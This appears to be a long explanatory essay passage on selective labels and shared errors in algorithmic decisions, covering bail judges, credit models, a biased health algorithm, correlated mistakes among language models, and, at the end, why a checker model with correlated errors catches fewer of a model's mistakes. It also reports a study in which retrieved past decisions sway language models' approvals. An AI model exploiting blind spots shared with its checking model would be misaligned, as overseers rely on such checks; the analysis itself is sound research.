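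Testing a model only on the people it approved can therefore mislead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that such tests of credit models misrepresent their accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. Suppose a bank approves 90% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones, and 5% of the borrowers in each group default. The bank can't tell from these equal default rates whether the 60% of self-employed applicants it rejected were good risks. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that training a model to equalise outcomes among accepted people can produce equal rates like these even when the groups as a whole are not equally qualified.

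### What a lenient loan officer reveals

Disagreement between decision-makers can also help estimate some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 100 loan applications to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 50, and 5% of those borrowers default, which is 2.5 people on average. The lenient officer approves 90, and 10% default, which is 9 people. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of applicants should be alike. The lenient officer's 40 extra approvals therefore account for 6.5 extra defaults, or about 16%. This gives the bank an estimated default rate for some of the applicants the strict officer refused.

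Whether the strict officer was too strict depends on what the loans are worth. If the bank earns $500 when a borrower repays and loses $2,000 when one defaults, it breaks even at a default rate of 20%. At 16%, the strict officer was turning away customers who would have been profitable on average.

Nobody knows whether the ten applicants whom even the lenient officer refused would have repaid a loan. If all 100 applicants had received loans, the default rate would have been between 9% (if all ten repaid) and 19% (if none did). With only the strict officer's records, the range would be 2.5% to 52.5%.

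If the bank replaced both officers with one model that approved the 50 highest-scoring applicants in every 100, then after a million applications it would know the default rate among its borrowers almost exactly. But the rate among the half it refused could still be anything from 0% to 100%. More data made it much easier to establish that a single model treats two groups differently, but it wouldn't narrow this range, because the model would refuse everyone below the same cutoff and the bank would never see whether they would have repaid.

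Other lenders can sometimes provide the same evidence as the lenient officer. If one bank refuses an applicant and another lends to them, the applicant's credit history shows whether they repaid. When both banks use the same model with the same cutoff, both refuse the applicant, so that evidence disappears too.

Having many human judges doesn't guarantee an answer, though. If all forty officers refuse everyone from a certain neighbourhood, the bank has no repayment records from there either. The 16% estimate also assumes that the officers affect defaults only by approving or refusing. That would be false if the lenient officer also offered longer repayment terms. And the estimate describes a real group of people only if the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did. If the two officers look for different things, the 40 extra approvals are a net figure, because the lenient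 officer would approve more than 40 people the strict one would refuse, and refuse some the strict one would approve.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency to test a new model, with a method they call contraction. An analyst starts with the lenient officer's 90 borrowers, since the bank knows whether each of them repaid, and has the model refuse the 40 it rates riskiest. That leaves 50 approvals, the same number as the strict officer made. If 1.5 of those 50 defaulted, compared with the strict officer's 2.5, the model chose better at the same approval rate. The analyst doesn't need to guess what refused applicants would have done, so the method can work even when officers relied on something missing from the file, such as an applicant's manner. However, the comparison somewhat favors the model, because the lenient officer has already removed ten applicants, perhaps for reasons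 the model couldn't have seen.

Past decisions can reveal more about a model's error rate when more officers made them and those officers' habits varied more. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* works out when the differences between past decision-makers' rules are enough to calculate that rate exactly, and when they only put limits on it.

### New York's bail judges

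The best-known uses of this idea come from New York City's courts. Soon after an arrest, a bail judge holds a hearing, usually a few minutes long, to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The courts rotate judges through shifts, so whether a defendant gets a strict or a lenient judge is largely luck.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared the judges with an algorithm that predicts how defendants will behave if released. In one simulation, following the algorithm's ranking reduced crime, which here includes missing a court date, by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers could use lenient judges' records to see what would happen if the algorithm jailed more of the people those judges had released. For people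 whom the judges jailed and the algorithm would have released, they had to rely on the outcomes of similar defendants. The judges may also have had aims that the algorithm ignored, such as preventing violent crime in particular.

In later work on the same court system, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

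*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) examines whether judges treated Black and white defendants who posed the same risk differently. It covers 595,186 cases between 2008 and 2013, decided by 268 judges. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. Among those released, Black defendants were 6.6 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested, which the paper calls misconduct. Some of the gap in release rates might therefore reflect a difference in risk, but nobody had observed the risk of the defendants who were kept in jail.

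To estimate the average risk of misconduct, the researchers imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone, so that the judge's records would show the misconduct rate for all defendants. No real judge released everyone, but several came close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, separately for Black and white defendants, and extended the curves to a release rate of 100%. The most flexible of their three types of curve gave an average risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

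With those two numbers, one can work out how often judges released people who would have caused no trouble:

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 767 | 695 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Released and committed none | 563 | 464 |
| Estimated number who would commit none if released | 654 | 564 |
| Share of that number whom judges released | 86% | 82% |

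The gap for these low-risk people is about 4 points. The same calculation for people who would commit misconduct gives release rates of 59% and 53%, a 6-point gap. Weighting the two gaps by the number of people in each category gives about 4.7 of the original 7.2 points. Arnold and colleagues also adjusted for the court and time of each hearing and found that 4.2 points of a 6.8-point gap, or 62%, came from judges treating equally risky people differently. Their other two curves gave 5.4 points, or 79%.

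The researchers checked their extrapolation in several ways. They repeated it with predicted misconduct, which they could calculate for every defendant, including those in jail, and the curves ended close to the known averages. They also calculated that if white defendants' risk was 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have had to be 51.6% for the disparity to vanish, a difference almost twice as large as the estimated one. Based on judges with a 90% release rate, and without extending the curve at all, the disparity must still be between 4 and 7 points. This last result is the most convincing because it depends least on the shape of the curve.

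The remaining assumptions are harder to check. One is that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining the defendant, which seems reasonable because bail judges make only one decision in a case. Another is that misconduct is a fair measure of what judges were supposed to predict. New York law required them to consider only whether defendants would miss court, but the main analysis also counts rearrests. Rearrests partly depend on where the police patrol, so this measure may itself be biased.

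The method can compare an algorithm with judges as well as judges with each other, but it estimates average risk from differences between judges. If the courts had used one algorithm with a fixed cutoff from the start, every point on the graph would have been in the same place, and the researchers would have had no curve to extend.

### A model whose patients all had health records

Outcomes are sometimes known regardless of what a model decides. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) were able to find a serious fault in a single widely used model because hospitals had patients' health records whatever the model decided about them.

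US health systems used the model to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while doctors helped decide for those between the 55th and 96th percentiles. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their health histories. Black patients with very high scores had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

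The researchers traced the gap to what the model predicted, each patient's future health-care costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the model scored them as if they were healthier. An auditor who took costs as the ground truth would have found nothing wrong. Checking the scores against recorded illness revealed the problem, but people who rarely see a doctor also have fewer recorded diagnoses, so the true gap may have been larger than the measured one.

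The researchers also used the outcomes to estimate that, without the bias, the Black share of patients who automatically qualified for help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of costs and chronic illnesses. The new version reduced the bias by 86%, according to Chicago Booth, or 84%, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*.

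Concentration spread the fault widely. PBS reports that health systems used the model for some 100 million people. But concentration also made the cause easier to find and fix, because there was one prediction target to change instead of thousands of doctors' separate ideas of who needed help.

The researchers later offered free help removing bias from other health-care algorithms, according to NIHCM, a health-care research foundation. Five years later, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, an international set of recommendations, called for people who publish health data to flag stand-in measures that carry a high risk of bias. It includes health-care cost, used to estimate need, as an example of a stand-in.

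### How decisions shape the records

A bank that keeps only its borrowers' outcomes will also use them to train the next version of its model. If the current version wrongly refuses self-employed people, the next version's training data will include no self-employed borrowers, and the error can become permanent.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that this can take a model as far from the right answer as its design allows. Their proof uses an example that is easy to turn into loans. Suppose 90% of applicants are self-employed, 10% are salaried, and every one of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative. It estimates the chance of repayment as

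1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for salaried applicants, and 1/(1 + e^θ) for self-employed applicants

and the bank lends when the estimate is at least 50%. If the bank could see everyone's outcome, the best setting would be θ = 0, which gives both groups an estimate of 50% and a loan. Now suppose θ starts slightly above 0. The estimate for self-employed people falls just below 50%, so only salaried people get loans. They all repay, and retraining on their records raises θ as far as it will go, to make the estimate for salaried people as high as possible. If the maximum is 3, the model ends up estimating a 95% chance of repayment for salaried applicants and 5% for self-employed ones, although no self-employed borrower has ever defaulted.

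A realistic model wouldn't have to lower one group's estimate to raise the other's, but it would still have no data to correct an estimate that was too low. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest keeping refused applicants in the training data, replacing their missing outcomes with a range of plausible repayment rates, and training the model for the worst case within that range. In lending simulations, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome. However, the method depends on a sensible range, which is hard to choose for a bank that has never lent to similar applicants.

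Records can influence a language model without retraining, because some systems look up similar past cases and show them to the model before it decides. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this on 65 refund, warranty and claim requests that were hard for one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to decide. They showed it three near-copies of each request along with the recorded decisions. Changing only those decisions, from denial to approval, raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. One guest requested a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek never approved this request in six attempts when the three similar cases were recorded as denied, and always approved it when the same cases were recorded as approved.

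Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, though less strongly, while the experiment detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39 points to 22. Showing only the facts of past cases, without the decisions, can also skew a model's judgments. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when they saw cases that deserved approval than when they saw cases that deserved denial, apparently because a borderline request looks weak beside a strong one.

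Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a system that consults its own past decisions could repeat its mistakes, though they didn't test such a system. A wrong refusal would go into the store, and the model would find it when a similar request arrived and refuse again. An auditor who checked only whether decisions were consistent with past practice would find nothing wrong.

Decisions can also change the outcome. If a model warns that a patient is likely to develop a disease, early treatment may prevent it, and the correct warning will look like a false alarm. A bank that charges supposedly risky borrowers a higher interest rate may cause some of the defaults its model predicted.

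### Random exceptions

The most direct way to learn about refused applicants is to approve a few of them at random. Suppose the bank picks 100 of its model's refusals by lottery, gives them loans, and 16 default. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases is √[p(1 − p)/n], which here is

√(0.16 × 0.84/100) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points. The usual margin of error is about twice that, so the default rate among all the model's refusals is probably within about 7 points of 16%. The range includes the break-even rate of 20%, so the bank can't yet be sure that it is refusing profitable customers. With 400 exceptions and the same default rate, the margin would be just under 4 points, and it could be fairly confident.

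The bank needs more exceptions from small groups to measure them accurately. If only 20 of the 100 are self-employed, the margin of error for that group would be about 16 points. The bank can give some applicants a better chance in the lottery, as long as it records each applicant's chance. If it approves one in ten refused self-employed applicants and one in a hundred of the others, each self-employed exception counts as ten people in the calculation and each of the others as a hundred.

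*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that analysts can measure an algorithm's performance exactly if two conditions hold. The selection mustn't depend on anything relevant that is missing from the records, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. A lottery meets both conditions. Human judges tend to break the first, because they notice things that they don't write down. A model with a fixed cutoff meets the first if the bank keeps all its inputs, but breaks the second, because people below the cutoff have no chance of selection.

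One model with a lottery can therefore provide better evidence than many judges do. Researchers studying New York's bail decisions had to check that judges were assigned almost at random, then extrapolate to defendants whom no judge had released. A bank that approves some applicants by lottery knows their odds of approval exactly. Without the lottery, the bank would learn less from its model's decisions than it did from those of forty inconsistent loan officers.

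### Leaving some cases to people, and looking near the cutoff

The bank could instead send a random tenth of its applications to loan officers. They will approve some people whom the model would have refused, and the bank can see whether those people repay. If officers approve the most promising fifth of the model's refusals and 8% of those borrowers default, the other four-fifths would probably default at a higher rate. But if the officers consistently pick good borrowers out of the refusals, they must be noticing something the model misses.

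The officers should decide before seeing the model's recommendation, because those who follow it supply little of the variation that makes their decisions useful. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others, and found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases.

The best time to collect this evidence may be before the model takes over. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which people make every real decision, some with the model's advice and some without, and analysts later estimate how the model would have done on its own. Combining results from groups that decide differently narrows the uncertainty. Suppose the model would approve 80 of every 100 applicants. Officers in one group approve 50 of those 80, of whom 48 repay and 2 default. Officers in the other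 group approve 52, of whom 44 repay and 8 default. Because applicants were assigned to the groups at random, at least 48 of the 80 would repay and at least 8 would default. That leaves 24 unknown, compared with 30 using only the first group or 28 using only the second.

A cutoff can also provide some evidence even when the lender makes no exceptions to it. If the pass mark is 60, applicants who score 60 or 61 should differ very little from those who score 58 or 59. Suppose the lender breaks even at a 20% default rate, and 8% of borrowers just above the mark default. The rate just below the mark is probably only slightly higher, so the mark looks too strict. An investigator can compare groups in the same way. If 4% of self-employed borrowers just above the mark default and 12% of salaried ones do, self-employed applicants have to be safer borrowers than salaried ones to be approved.

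Evidence from near the cutoff is weakest where the worst errors may be, as with an applicant who scored 20 because the form had no box for irregular income. Lowering the pass mark from 60 to 50 provides more evidence, because the model is more lenient for a while and its results can be compared with those under the old mark. But the two marks apply at different times, unlike the standards of two officers working side by side, and the economy may have changed in between.

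### What random exceptions cost, and whether they are fair

In the example with 100 exceptions, the bank earns $42,000 from the 84 borrowers who repay and loses $32,000 on the 16 who default, for a profit of $10,000. If 40 had defaulted, it would have lost $50,000. The bank runs the lottery because it can't know beforehand how many will default. IBM Research (2021) treats this as a trade-off between the cost of a decision now and the value of better decisions later. An institution that expects to use a model on millions of people can justify many more exceptions than one with a few hundred cases.

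Exceptions can hurt borrowers as well as the bank, since a borrower who defaults can end up with debts and a damaged credit record. In bail cases, a released defendant may harm strangers, so a court could hardly release people by lottery regardless of how dangerous they seemed. It might hold a lottery among people accused of minor offences who had just missed the cutoff for release. Exceptions should also go only in the person's favour. Jailing people at random to test whether the algorithm was right to release them would be indefensible. It would also be pointless, because the court wouldn't learn how they would have behaved if released.

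In welfare, an office often doesn't learn whether a favourable decision was right, because it discovers fraud and overpayment mainly by investigating. The equivalent of a random exception is therefore a random check on claims that the model passed. These checks burden people who have done nothing to attract suspicion, and Robodebt showed how badly people can be harmed when failing to reply automatically leaves them with a debt. A random check should leave the claim unchanged unless the office itself finds proof of an error.

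A refused applicant might object that someone with the same score got a loan by luck. That is unequal treatment, and it deliberately restores a little of the noise that the model removed. But the amount is small and the bank can disclose it, whereas chance played a much larger, undisclosed part in the Miami asylum decisions. Refusing everyone below the line is also unfair to those who would have repaid, and if the bank makes no exceptions, nobody can find out that they would have.

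Protecting the people in the lottery can bias the measurement. The calculation assumes that exceptions behave as they would with an ordinary loan. If the bank promised to forgive their debts, more of them might stop paying, and the higher default rate would make the model's refusals look more justified than they were. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but they are also easier to repay, so they could make the refusals look less justified than they were.

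## Measuring whether separate decision-makers make the same mistakes

A bank can use a lottery to learn whether its model refuses people who would have repaid, but not whether those people could have borrowed elsewhere. That depends on whether other lenders make the same mistakes. The number of lenders is a poor guide to this, because several may rely on the same model or similar ones without outsiders knowing. An investigator can still look for hidden concentration by measuring how often separate institutions fail the same person.

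### The failure matrix

The measurement starts with a table with a row for each person and a column for each decision-maker. Each cell contains 1 if the decision-maker got that person's case wrong and 0 if not. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues call this table the failure matrix in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). The average of a column is one decision-maker's error rate, which is all that an ordinary accuracy test measures. A row containing only 1s is a systemic failure. As the example of the three lenders showed, decision-makers with the same error rates can produce many such rows or hardly any.

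Some systemic failures happen by chance, especially when the decision-makers are inaccurate, so an investigator needs a baseline. Toups and colleagues use the rate that would occur if the decision-makers erred independently, which is the product of their error rates. One of their datasets, DIGIT, contains about 2,000 recordings of people saying a single digit. Commercial speech recognition systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google misheard 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of them. Independent errors would make all three fail on

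0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 ≈ 0.027

or 2.7% of the recordings, which is about 53. In fact all three failed on 12.9%, or about 258. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, misheard about 434 recordings. If errors were independent, the other two systems would both have failed on 12% of those, but they both failed on 59%. A user whom the best system misheard usually gained nothing by trying the others.

In all eleven of their datasets, which also covered facial expressions and the sentiment of written reviews, Toups and colleagues found more systemic failures than would be expected if the systems erred independently. The systems date from 2020 to 2022, so their error rates aren't a good guide to current models. The method still applies, and so does the warning that a vendor can report falling error rates year after year while the people whom every system fails are no better off. Between 2020 and 2021,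 Amazon's sentiment system reduced its errors on 12,000 reviews by 303. Among the reviews that both of its competitors got wrong, it corrected 78 old errors and made 78 new ones, so the number of systemic failures didn't change. Across all the updates that improved a system, only about 10% of the improvement came on cases that both competitors got wrong, although those cases made up 27% of the errors the system could have corrected.

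### Human judges share mistakes too

Toups and colleagues also compared two medical models with two dermatologists. All four judged from photographs whether 656 skin lesions were malignant, and their answers were checked against biopsies. Both dermatologists misjudged 155 lesions and both judged 356 correctly, which leaves 145 that only one misjudged. Their error rates therefore average 35%. If they had erred independently, they would both have misjudged at most 12% of the lesions (0.35²), but they both misjudged 24%.

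The models' errors also overlapped more than expected by chance, but less than the dermatologists' did. Two dermatologists are a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that human judges make independent errors. Doctors share training and habits, and some malignant lesions probably look harmless to almost anyone, so replacing many people with a few models doesn't necessarily replace independent errors with shared ones.

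The models did worse than the dermatologists in one respect, because the overlap between the models' errors varied with skin tone. They failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent for patients with the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often for those with the lightest. The overlap between the dermatologists' errors didn't vary significantly with skin tone, a difference that can't be seen from the overall rate alone.

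### The effective number of independent deciders

The failure matrix also shows how much a group's size exaggerates the number of separate opinions in it. Suppose the errors of n deciders all have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two deciders' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, whereas independent deciders would have σ²/n. The group is therefore only as good as a smaller group of independent deciders, whose number is

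n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A group of n decision-makers counts as n independent ones if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and as one if ρ is 1. The two dermatologists' errors had a correlation of at least 0.51, so they count as at most about 1.3 independent dermatologists. Weak correlations matter in large groups. Forty loan officers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as about eight.

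Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured ρ for small language models answering questions with two possible answers. Copies of the same model don't always answer alike, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.68. Ten copies therefore count as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

and no number of copies can count as more than 1/0.68, or about 1.5. The researchers also had copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated market. With anywhere from 5 to 40 copies, the market was right between 66% and 70% of the time, no better than the 70% that one copy managed alone. Errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of those would count as 2.2.

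The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the correlations unusually high. However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.39, for nine different models on a labelling task, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

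The effective number describes how much a group gains by averaging or voting. It can't replace the count of systemic failures, because it uses only the correlations between pairs of decision-makers, which don't determine how often three of them fail together.

### Language models that give the same wrong answers

When a question has several wrong answers, an investigator can also check whether two models choose the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

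Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but they may increasingly make the same ones. The pattern continues in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the other models often outvoted it.

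Shared wrong answers can also reveal a connection between models that nobody has announced. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, Palmyra X v3, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions on one leaderboard. On 99.87% of those, around 3,000 questions, they gave the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. The match doesn't prove that the models are related, but it gives reason to investigate, and an investigator can find it without access to either company's code or contracts.

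To see how shared errors could affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers decided independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the employers used language models picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not an error rate. The simulated employers hired the best people when they all used the latest models, despite the overlap in their choices, so an individual employer has little reason to choose a worse model for the sake of variety.

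### Ten hiring models and the same applicants

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the stage of development at which hiring models become so alike. They tested ten open models from different developers, each in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained version, which has also learned to follow instructions and give useful answers.

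Each of ten models chose which of two invented applicants to interview for a job in one of 76 occupations. The researchers generated the applicants from data on real careers. In each pair, they varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest different combinations of race, sex and age, and they repeated every choice 20 times. They counted the applicant whose details varied as excluded if at least nine models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

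The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. For comparison, if ten models each rejected half of the applicants at random, at least nine would reject the same person 1.1% of the time. If all ten rejected the same half, they would exclude 50%.

Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. The post-trained models gave more weight to how well an applicant's skills and experience fit the job, so they tended to pick the same person. Employers want this, and when two people compete for one interview, one has to be rejected. The difference in exclusion by age is harder to defend. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants whose graduation year suggested they were 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% of those who seemed to be 22 to 35. The two groups had the same qualifications, because the researchers had changed only the names and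 dates. Post-training shifted eight of the ten models further against older applicants.

The percentages depend on the experiment's design. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time instead of choosing between two, the post-trained models excluded about half of all applicants, though older people still did worse. The models' agreement about age matters more than the percentages. Kline and colleagues found that racial discrimination by American employers varied a great deal between companies, so a Black applicant could do better by applying elsewhere. An older applicant gains less from doing so if nearly every employer's model favors younger people.

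### Why separate audits miss shared errors

An audit of one model measures only one column of the failure matrix. Averaging each column separately does not show how often the models fail on the same cases. The best of the three DIGIT systems has an error rate of 21.7%, so the three error rates are consistent with any rate of systemic failure from zero to 21.7%.

The same is true of impact ratios. Suppose three employers' screening tools each advance 50% of men and 40% of women, which gives a ratio of 0.8 and just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the tools decide independently, 12.5% of men and 21.6% of women who apply to all three employers are rejected by all three. If the tools are the same model, those figures are 50% and 60%. The employers would publish identical audits in both cases, and New York's Local Law 144 doesn't require anything that would distinguish them. Bone and colleagues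 want regulators to run standard tests that compare employers' models with each other.

To fill in the matrix, an investigator needs several institutions' decisions on the same people, but each institution normally holds only its own column. A regulator could link their records or send the same test files to every institution's model, which takes far less effort than getting every bank's loan officers to read them. The test set doesn't need to be huge. In a sample of 100 DIGIT recordings, one would expect about 13 systemic failures, compared with about 3 if errors were independent. When errors are rare, even a few shared ones stand out, because three lenders that each make errors in 2% of cases would all fail the same person only about once in 125,000 cases if their errors were independent.

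Finding out which decisions were correct is harder. Lending records don't show whether people refused by every lender would have repaid, so an investigator can count the shared refusals but can't tell how many were mistakes. If even one lender approves a random selection of the applicants it would normally refuse, their repayment records will provide some of the missing answers for all the lenders.

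Testing a model in isolation can also mislead its users. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for two companies that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The companies choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A company can use its own evaluator, who makes mistakes independently of the other company's, or an algorithm that gives both companies the same list.

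The proof needs two conditions. When two independent lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must still be better, on average, than the second name on that list. The company that chooses second must also do better, on average, if the first company used a less accurate list. Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators, but the two companies would hire better people overall if neither used it. Each company still does better by using it, whatever the other does. If both use it, the second company to choose has to take the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice, whereas an independent evaluator would assess the candidates separately.

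The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. Suppose two companies each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either company. Under a standard model of ranking errors, if each company uses its own evaluator, and each evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, the two hires are worth 124.1 in total, on average. If both companies use the same algorithm, which ranks the best candidate first 59% of the time, the average total is 123.3. Neither company could discover this loss by testing the algorithm against its own evaluator, because the algorithm would do better in that test.

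### Where shared errors come from

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. They divided the actual rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently, so a score of 1 means no excess. The DIGIT systems would score 4.9.

In one set of experiments, models trained on census and credit records predicted different things about people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. Either all the models learned from the same people's records, or each learned from different people drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally led to more systemic failure, but the models' error rates were almost identical either way, so an accuracy test wouldn't have shown the difference. Comparing racial groups in the census data wouldn't have revealed much either, because the models were failing the same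 individuals, and the score for groups stayed close to 1 while the score for individuals was higher.

Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. If two vendors build on the same foundation model, that is therefore a reason to measure whether they make the same errors, but it isn't evidence that they do.

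*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains one way shared data can cause shared errors. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a good borrower of an unusual kind, perhaps someone paid by a foreign employer. A set of 1,000 past loans has a 37% chance of including nobody like that (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it includes nobody, every model trained on it may reject such people and can still be extremely accurate overall. If three lenders each collected their own 1,000 records, the chance that all three sets would miss this group would be only 5%. One shared set of 3,000 records would have the same 5% chance of missing it, so the danger comes as much from the small size of the shared set as from the sharing.

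### Shared flaws or hard cases?

Errors can also overlap because some cases are difficult for everybody. Three systems that have nothing in common may all fail on a recording of someone mumbling beside a busy road. Jo argues that claims of excessive agreement often depend on ignoring this. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Jo's co-authors include Manish Raghavan, who helped start the research on algorithmic monoculture, and Nikhil Garg, who worked on the study of 71 and 349 models.

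The DIGIT result shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a quarter of the recordings are hard, and each system errs on them twice as often as it does overall. On the hard recordings the error rates are 43%, 52% and 94%, so independent systems would all fail on 21%. On the others the rates are 14%, 17% and 31%, and all three would fail on 0.8%. Together that makes 5.9% of all recordings, more than double the original baseline. A more extreme assumption removes the excess completely:

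| Assumption about the recordings | Systemic failures if errors are otherwise independent |
|---|---|
| All are equally hard | 2.7% |
| A quarter are hard, and each system's error rate doubles on them | 5.9% |
| A fifth are very hard, with error rates of 80%, 85% and 93% | 12.9% |
| Actual result | 12.9% |

The only evidence for the error rates in the third row is that they produce the right total. Jo proves that for any pattern of agreement, some set of hidden differences between cases will make the deciders look independent. An analyst will therefore see monoculture everywhere if they allow for too little variation in difficulty, and never see it if they allow for too much.

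Jo and his co-authors reanalysed data from the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used, and estimated the difficulty of each question, including how tempting each wrong answer was. Most of the apparent excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

That doesn't settle the matter, because the estimates of difficulty came from the models' own mistakes. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, they seemed to share almost no errors beyond what difficulty explained. Their shared errors became visible when the analysis also included other companies' models. If all the models in a study have the same flaw, the questions that expose it look like hard questions, so monoculture is hardest to measure when it is most complete. On the leaderboard with the more varied models, a more detailed analysis found clusters that matched the models' developers better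 than the models' abilities, so Jo concludes that some monoculture is real.

Human answers can provide evidence of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. Toups and colleagues found that all three commercial systems misread some facial expressions on which ten human labellers agreed, so difficulty for humans can't explain those failures. The skin lesion results, however, suggest that shared errors can reflect difficulty for humans. On the 356 lesions that both dermatologists judged correctly, the two models' errors overlapped no more than chance would produce. The overlap beyond chance was concentrated on lesions that the dermatologists had also got wrong.

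Toups and colleagues note that someone whom every system fails suffers the same harm whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. If a case is hard for everyone, a second opinion won't help much and the institutions need better information. If the institutions share a flaw, a different kind of decision-maker might get the case right.

Jo recommends deciding in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as innocent, then checking whether other reasonable choices lead to the same conclusion. That decision can hide the problem an investigator is looking for. If no lender's application form has a box for irregular income, self-employed applicants will be hard for every lender's model to assess. An analyst who adjusts for how hard applicants are to assess may then report that the lenders err independently. Giving loan officers full bank records for some of the same applicants would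 help show whether the difficulty comes from the applicants or the form.

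## Using people and other models to check the model

When lenders share the same mistakes, a wrongly refused applicant gains nothing by applying to another lender. A bank that has its model's decisions checked before they take effect faces a similar problem, because the checker can catch only the mistakes it doesn't make itself. The checker might be a loan officer, another company's model, or a second copy of the bank's own model.

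### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose a model approves or refuses loans and gets 10% of them wrong. A checker with the same error rate decides each case again, and the bank takes a closer look whenever the two disagree. A wrong decision escapes only if the checker makes the same mistake. If e is the error rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases that are wrong and unflagged is

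e² + ρe(1 − e)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the model and the checker are both wrong on 1% of decisions. If ρ is 0.6, they are both wrong on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. The independent checker catches nine in ten of the model's wrong decisions, while the correlated one catches fewer than four in ten.

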